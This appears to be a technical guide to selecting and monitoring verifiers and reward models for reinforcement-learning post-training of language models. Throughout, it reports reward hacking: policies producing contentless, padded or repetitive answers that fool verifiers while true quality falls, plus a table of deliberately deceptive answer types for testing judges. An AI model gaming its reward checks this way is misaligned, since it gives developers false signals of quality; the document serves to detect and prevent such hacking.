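Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) compared rules with language models for checking mathematical answers against a key. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, usually because of the format. The rules rejected more correct answers from stronger policies, which solved harder problems with more complicated answers.

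A hybrid verifier reduced this problem by using a language model to recheck answers that the rules rejected. Huang and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy with rules alone and with a hybrid that used an ordinary 1.5B model. The policy's best results, averaged over six maths benchmarks, were 55.0 with rules alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took about 26% longer.

Fine-tuning the 1.5B model for verification made it better on the fixed test but worse in training. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. After about 450 training steps, however, the policy learned to produce some answers with no meaningful content that the fine-tuned model accepted. The training reward rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o, the reference evaluator, fell. Even the best checkpoint scored only 55.6.

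Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers of many sizes with 13 kinds of deceptive answers. Larger models generally accepted fewer of these answers as correct, but specialisation could matter more than size. The general Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of them on average, while the maths version of the same size accepted 12.0%. Qwen2.5-32B accepted one kind 17% of the time, though the 14B and 72B versions never did. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that larger judges are not reliably safer.

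The most robust verifiers were small models trained to give a verdict without written reasoning. In each of the main categories of deceptive answers, a 0.5B version wrongly accepted at most 0.4% and a 3B version at most 1.1%. When the 3B version provided the rewards in a training run, its score stayed within 0.004 of the reference evaluator's throughout. In the chat experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, policies trained with judges that also gave verdicts without written reasoning eventually collapsed. The small verifiers had an answer key, which probably explains much of the difference, because comparing a result with a key requires little reasoning.

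A larger verifier can still be the better choice. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with models that predicted whether a program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30B verifier and 0.704 with a 4B one. Each score came from a single run, and the two verifiers differed in both accuracy and the kinds of mistakes they made.

### Checks before training

A developer can look for exploitable errors by testing the verifier on a small set of deliberately bad answers, with the same prompt and output format as in training.

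| Kind of answer | How to make it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Leave the answer blank or include only filler | The verifier accepts it |
| Padded | Add true but irrelevant material to an ordinary answer | The score rises |
| Off-topic | Use a good answer to a different prompt | The verifier accepts it |
| Overconfident | Rewrite a wrong answer in a more certain tone | The score rises |

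The results should be compared with the policy's average reward on the same prompts, because training will reinforce any answer the policy produces that earns more than this average. In the earlier example, any kind of bad answer that the verifier accepts more than 38% of the time would be a danger at the start of training. Lower rates also matter on hard prompts, where the average reward is close to zero. If the verifier accepts none of 200 bad answers of one kind, the true acceptance rate for that kind is probably below 1.5%.

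Invented answers can reveal a weakness in the verifier, but not whether the policy will exploit it. The ordinary 1.5B model in the hybrid verifier failed several of these tests, yet the policy never exploited it, perhaps because the policy was too weak. It also helps to sample many answers per prompt from the policy, label the highest-scoring ones, and look for mistakes that recur across prompts, since training is most likely to amplify those.

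Passing the tests doesn't guarantee safety. Gupta and Joshi describe developers who retrained a judge on known deceptive inputs. This prevented collapse in their training runs, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Signs to watch during training

It is impossible to tell from the training log alone whether a policy is exploiting its verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* with two hypothetical cases that have the same verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the policy learns the same things and the logs look the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information about whether the accepted answers are correct.

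Moya and colleagues showed how training can exploit a verifier's errors. They trained a 0.5B model to replace digits according to a rule, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they labelled a quarter of the accepted answers and used the labels to correct the training updates, 95.2% were correct. The task made the verifier unusually easy to exploit, because each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass.

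The clearest warning sign is a verifier score that keeps rising while the reference evaluator's score stays flat or falls. Huang and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. A smaller sample can reveal a large change. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong at one checkpoint and 30% at a later one, labelling 100 accepted answers from each gives a difference of about 3.6 standard errors.

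Answer length is easier to track and often useful, as with the rubric-trained policies whose answers grew until they reached the length limit. But hacking can occur without longer answers. In the sufficiency-proxy experiment, explanations became shorter while the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Problems the verifier can't detect, such as irrelevant citations or repeated openings, are therefore worth tracking. A sudden increase in groups where every answer gets full marks is another reason to read a sample.

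If the two scores diverge, the developer should stop training, label some of the accepted answers and fix the verifier before resuming from an earlier checkpoint. Using a more reliable verifier on some training steps can also help. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly overcame a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. The developer should not use the reference evaluator for this, because it has to stay out of the training.

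## Trial training runs, cost and a worked choice

A static test and a set of deliberately bad answers can narrow a list of candidate verifiers to two or three. To choose among those, a developer has to train the policy with each one for a while and compare the results. Results often differ less between two good candidates than between two runs with the same candidate, so a careless trial can be expensive and still not show which candidate is better.

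### Designing the trial

A fair trial changes only the verifier, so every run starts from the same policy and uses the same prompts, group size, learning rate, length limit and number of steps. Xie and colleagues chose the KL penalty, length limit and checkpoint in separate development runs, then varied only the judge in the comparison.

Identical settings can still favour one kind of verifier. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an account of post-training a large open model, describes a search agent whose judge gave partial credit and sometimes gave the same answer different scores. GRPO amplified this noise because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of 16 scores higher than 15 tied ones, it gets an advantage of +3.75 whether it leads by 1.0 or by 0.1. In two runs that differed only in this division, the agent scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on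 held-out questions without it and between 49.7 and 58.7 with it. If one candidate verifier is much noisier than another, it is worth trying each with and without the division.

Each candidate also needs several runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the tasks and the sampled answers. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a modified version on competition maths, using three seeds. The modified version was 1.0 points ahead on first attempts with one seed, but 0.1 and 0.5 points behind with the other two.

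Noise varies widely between projects. In *MLToolBench* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds was between 0.6 and 1.0 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it was 4.4 points, and changing the seed had a larger effect than any change to the data or the training recipe. Three runs also give an imprecise estimate of the noise, since the 95% interval for the 4.4-point standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

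Using the same seeds for every candidate can make the comparison more precise. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), two training methods shared three seeds, and the gaps between them for a 1.5B model were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard deviation of these gaps is 0.17, compared with 0.76 expected if the runs were unrelated. But in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the gaps varied slightly more than expected for unrelated runs (a standard deviation of 0.78 against 0.61). Sharing seeds takes no extra compute, but a developer shouldn't count on it to reduce the number of runs needed.

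More seeds don't make up for a small test set. *Rufus-Air* reports that two evaluations of the same checkpoint on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 differed by 4.6 points, even with eight answers per problem. A trial therefore needs a few hundred test prompts. It also needs a stopping point fixed in advance. *MLToolBench*, for example, used the final checkpoint of every run.

The reference evaluator should come from a different model family than the candidates, and preferably there should be several. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared two 7B reward models by training a policy with each, then had four models from different companies grade the results. One policy won by an average margin of 12.9%. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

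People should then check the evaluator on answers from the trained policies. Raychev and colleagues point out that their evaluator's agreement with human votes on existing stories does not establish that it would agree on stories from a policy optimised against a judge. In the blind audit by Xie and colleagues, the human and GPT-4o agreed on 69 of the 72 pairs on which both had a clear preference. But each pair compared a trained policy with the untrained one, and the difference was often obvious. Comparing answers from the policies trained with the two leading candidates is a harder and more useful test. With 100 clear preferences, the standard error is about five percentage points, so this audit can reveal a badly biased evaluator but can't confirm a small lead.

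### How long a trial should last

A short run can miss reward hacking that starts late. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with two generative reward models, of 14B and 32B parameters, that had similar benchmark scores. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the 32B model saw its average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapse. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed this.

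In the mathematics experiment with a fine-tuned 1.5B verifier, the policy began to exploit the verifier after about 450 steps. The comparison of 7B reward models by four evaluators lasted 100 steps, which is long enough to measure early gains but too short to rule out later exploitation. Step counts aren't directly comparable between projects because batch sizes and learning rates differ. KL divergence from the starting policy is a better basis for comparison, but a trial provides little evidence about training at larger divergences than it reached.

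To set the length of the trial runs, a developer can train once with the candidate that needs the least compute, for as long as the final run will last, and record the reference score and KL divergence at regular intervals. The trials can then stop at the point where that run had made most of its gain. Afterwards, the developer can extend one run for each of the two leading candidates to the full length. A collapse is usually large enough to see in a single run, but a small difference in gain takes several seeds to detect.

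If the final run is short, the trial can cover all of it. *Rufus-Air* put training with a learned reward model last, after the stages with more reliable rewards, to give the policy less time to exploit the reward model. The released model came from iteration 29 of this final stage.

### What judging costs

For a judge that checks one criterion at a time, the cost of a training run is

judging cost = prompts × answers per prompt × criteria per answer × price per call,

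where a prompt counts again each time the run reuses it. The runs by Xie and colleagues used eight prompts per step for 800 steps, or 6,400 in total. With four answers per prompt and about 7.5 criteria per answer, that makes 192,000 calls. At a tenth of a cent per call, a judge on a provider's servers would cost $192.

A judge that compares answers in pairs needs n(n − 1)/2 calls to cover every pair among n answers, which is 6 calls for four answers and 120 for sixteen. Judging each pair in both orders doubles this. A double-elimination tournament, which *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used to turn comparisons into scores, needs only about 30 calls for sixteen answers.

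These figures matter only relative to the cost of the rest of training. If the rest of training costs 1 and judging with the cheapest candidate costs s, a verifier that costs k times as much brings the total to 1 + s × k. With s at 2%, a judge that costs 35 times as much raises the total from 1.02 to 1.70. With s at 0.02%, the same judge raises it by less than 1%. For instance, judging time differed 10.7-fold between the small classifier and the 8B judge, but total training time differed much less.

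A judge can be affordable but too slow for training. *Rufus-Air* used Qwen3-32B to judge its search agent because each training step required scores for 512 attempts, and used a stronger, independent judge for evaluation.

### How developers say they chose

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe very different choices. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues chose their reward model mainly by its RewardBench score and used a 72B model to train 8B and 14B policies. They caution that training itself adds variance and that there is no consensus on which benchmark best identifies a good reward model.

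Nvidia used a larger reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), training Qwen3-235B to reason about answers before scoring them. It chose this kind of model because, according to the report, such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder to exploit. The developers tracked the reward model's progress on two public benchmarks and an internal test set. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the same approach and compared all pairs of answers to each prompt.

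Other developers used reward models much smaller than the policy. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how Shopee, an online retailer, used an 8B reward model to train a policy with roughly a hundred billion parameters. The team chose the reward model's base model for its reasoning ability and tested the trained reward model on in-house data. When a reference answer was available, the reward model only had to decide whether the policy's answer was at least as good, which is easier than scoring that answer on its own.

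*Rufus-Air* also used an 8B reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, because it was open and made the work easier to reproduce. Training with it raised the policy's score on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts from 38.6 to 53.0. The policy still trailed two comparable models on those prompts, and the developers had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

These reports show that reward models can work when they are much larger or much smaller than the policy. They are weak evidence about which is better, since the policies, tasks and reward designs all differ between them.

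### An invented case with four candidates

Suppose a developer wants to train a policy with GRPO and rubrics, and has four candidate judges. The numbers are invented. The fourth column shows how many deliberately bad answers each judge accepted.

| Candidate | Static accuracy | Groups with all scores equal (%) | Bad answers accepted (%) | Judging cost relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1.7B with a trained classifier | 0.81 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
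| B: 8B, prompted | 0.79 | 22 | 6 | 10 |
| C: 32B, prompted | 0.85 | 12 | 4 | 35 |
| D: frontier model by API | 0.88 | 25 | 2 | 200 |

B is not worth choosing because A is better on every measure and costs a tenth as much. The other three involve trade-offs. D is the most accurate and the hardest to fool, but a quarter of its groups would give the policy nothing to learn from.

The developer trains the policy with A, C and D, using three seeds each. Suppose a full run costs 100 units before judging, and judging with A adds 2.

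| Candidate | Average gain in reference score | Standard deviation across seeds | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 0.010 | 102 |
| C | 0.066 | 0.012 | 170 |
| D | 0.058 | 0.011 | 500 |

C is ahead of A by 0.004. The standard error of this gap is

√(0.010² / 3 + 0.012² / 3) = 0.009,

so the lead is less than half a standard error. D's deficit is also well within the noise, so there is no need to explain why the most accurate judge came last.

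To bring the standard error down to 0.002, half the size of the gap, the developer would need

(0.010² + 0.012²) / 0.002² = 61

seeds for each candidate. If each trial is a fifth as long as a full run, 61 seeds with A and 61 with C would cost about 3,300 units, as much as 32 full runs with A. If sharing seeds halved the standard deviation of the gap, about 15 seeds each would be enough, but that would still cost as much as eight full runs.

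The developer should therefore choose A. C would make the full run 67% more expensive for an expected improvement of 0.004, and the savings from choosing A could pay for more training or better prompts. C could still be better than A, since a 95% interval for its advantage runs from about −0.021 to 0.029.

A much larger policy would change the choice. If the rest of the run cost 10,000 units, a full run would cost 10,002 with A and 10,070 with C. The difference is less than 1%, so even an uncertain advantage could justify C.

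The next step is to run A for longer and keep C as a check. C can score a few hundred of the policy's answers at every checkpoint, which takes little compute compared with scoring all of them. If A's and C's scores diverge, C can also replace A on some training steps.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger judge

A developer can also use a small verifier to score every answer and pass only the doubtful cases to a larger one. If A passed 10% of its cases to C, judging would cost 1 + 0.10 × 35 = 4.5 times as much as with A alone, compared with 35 times if C judged every answer. In the invented case, a full run would cost 109 units.

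The difficulty is deciding which cases to pass on. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, distinguish two reasons a reward model may be uncertain. Two answers may be so close in quality that people would disagree about which is better, in which case a stronger judge can't help much. Or the answers may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and then a judge that generalises better can correct the reward model.

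Their reward model compares two answers and estimates the difference in quality as g/u, where g is its raw estimate and u measures how unfamiliar the pair is. The value of u starts at 1 and grows with distance from the training data. Suppose the threshold for u is 1.5. A pair with g = 0.2 and u = 1 stays with the reward model, even though the two answers are close in estimated quality. A pair with g = 3 and u = 2 goes to the judge, even though the reward model predicts a clear winner.

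The method then uses both models' estimates in the policy update. An answer's advantage is its average estimated lead over the other answers to the same prompt, so either model can estimate each difference. Four answers form six pairs, and if only one pair is unfamiliar, the method calls the large judge once instead of six times.

With the same number of judge calls, this method beat sending random pairs to the judge in both benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. The benefit could be large where reward models are weak. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a verifier can judge correctly despite an attractive style, a strong 8B reward model scored 46.6%, below chance, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9%.

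Escalation does not protect against mistakes the small verifier makes on answers that look familiar. A policy that learns to exploit these mistakes will get high scores without triggering escalation. The larger judge should therefore also score a random sample of the cases the small verifier does not escalate. For a classifier like A, it is also unclear whether a probability near 0.5 means the case is close or merely unfamiliar.

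### Switching among reward models during training

Another option is to choose among several reward models during training. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to be better.

For each batch of prompts, LASeR selects the reward model k with the highest value of

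c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c).

The vector c is an average numerical representation of the prompts, and θₖ holds the weights learned for that reward model, so the first term predicts how useful the model will be for this batch. The second term is larger when the model has rarely been used on similar prompts, and α sets the weight of this term. The selected model ranks the policy's answers, and the policy learns from the resulting pairs through a form of DPO. The outcome then updates Aₖ and θₖ.

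Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with four 7B reward models and a Llama 3 8B policy. The table shows average accuracy over three reasoning benchmarks.

| How the reward model was chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest RewardBench score, used throughout | 74.87 |
| Random choice for each batch | 74.74 |
| All four, with scores averaged | 73.65 |
| All four, keeping the pairs on which they agreed most | 75.41 |
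| LASeR | 76.32 |

The top-ranked reward model did barely better than a model picked at random for each batch. Averaging all four models' scores gave the worst result in the table. It also took about twice as long as LASeR, because every model had to score every answer.

LASeR's weak point is its measure of success. The bandit favours reward models that lead to a low training loss, which means the policy easily learned to separate the preferred answers from the others. Random labels are hard to learn, so the method can avoid a noisy reward model. But a reward model that always scores the longer answer higher is also easy to learn from, and the bandit might come to favour it. LASeR therefore needs a reference evaluator as much as a single verifier does.

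*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) identifies three other weaknesses in LASeR. It uses one reward model for a whole batch, although different models may suit different prompts. It can settle on a poor model too early, and it starts with no information about the candidates' strengths. The paper's method, BayesianRouter, first learns from labelled pairs which reward model tends to be right on which kind of pair. During training, it keeps a probability distribution for each model's usefulness, draws one value from each distribution, and uses the model with the highest draw. A model with little evidence has a wide distribution, so it occasionally has the highest draw and is tried again.

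BayesianRouter did better than LASeR, single reward models and ensembles on tests of instruction following and reasoning. Wu and Lu designed it for online DPO and did not test it with PPO. Neither study shows when a larger model is worth its cost, because Wu and Lu leave the trade-off between accuracy and price to future work, and all four reward models in the LASeR experiment were the same size. Switching makes most sense when a project covers several kinds of task and no candidate is best at all of them. If the tasks are easy to tell apart, assigning a verifier to each by hand is simpler.

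### When to choose again

A choice of verifier is only valid for the conditions of the trial. The most common reason to repeat the trial is that the policy has become stronger, so its mistakes are harder to detect and its answers may all get the same high score. The developer can first label a few hundred new answers and remeasure verifier accuracy and the share of groups in which all answers get the same score. A new trial is necessary only if the current verifier has clearly become worse or another candidate has overtaken it.

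New prompts can cause problems even if the policy stays the same. Xie and colleagues trained one classifier on science rubrics and another on medical ones. On medical answers, the science classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.718, while the medical classifier had 0.782. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. In an early experiment, leaving maths prompts in the chat stage lowered the policy's AIME 2025 result by 2%.

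Sometimes it is better to change the prompts than the verifier. *Rufus-Air* tried a more varied set of prompts for its final stage, but the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably, and the policy got worse at science and at following instructions. *Rufus-Air* then kept the reward model and switched to simpler prompts.

Changing the rubric also calls for a new test, because it changes what the verifier rewards. *Rufus-Air* used rubrics that listed only what an answer must contain, and the policy's answers became shorter during training. When the developers added optional criteria, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers aimed at meeting as many criteria as possible.
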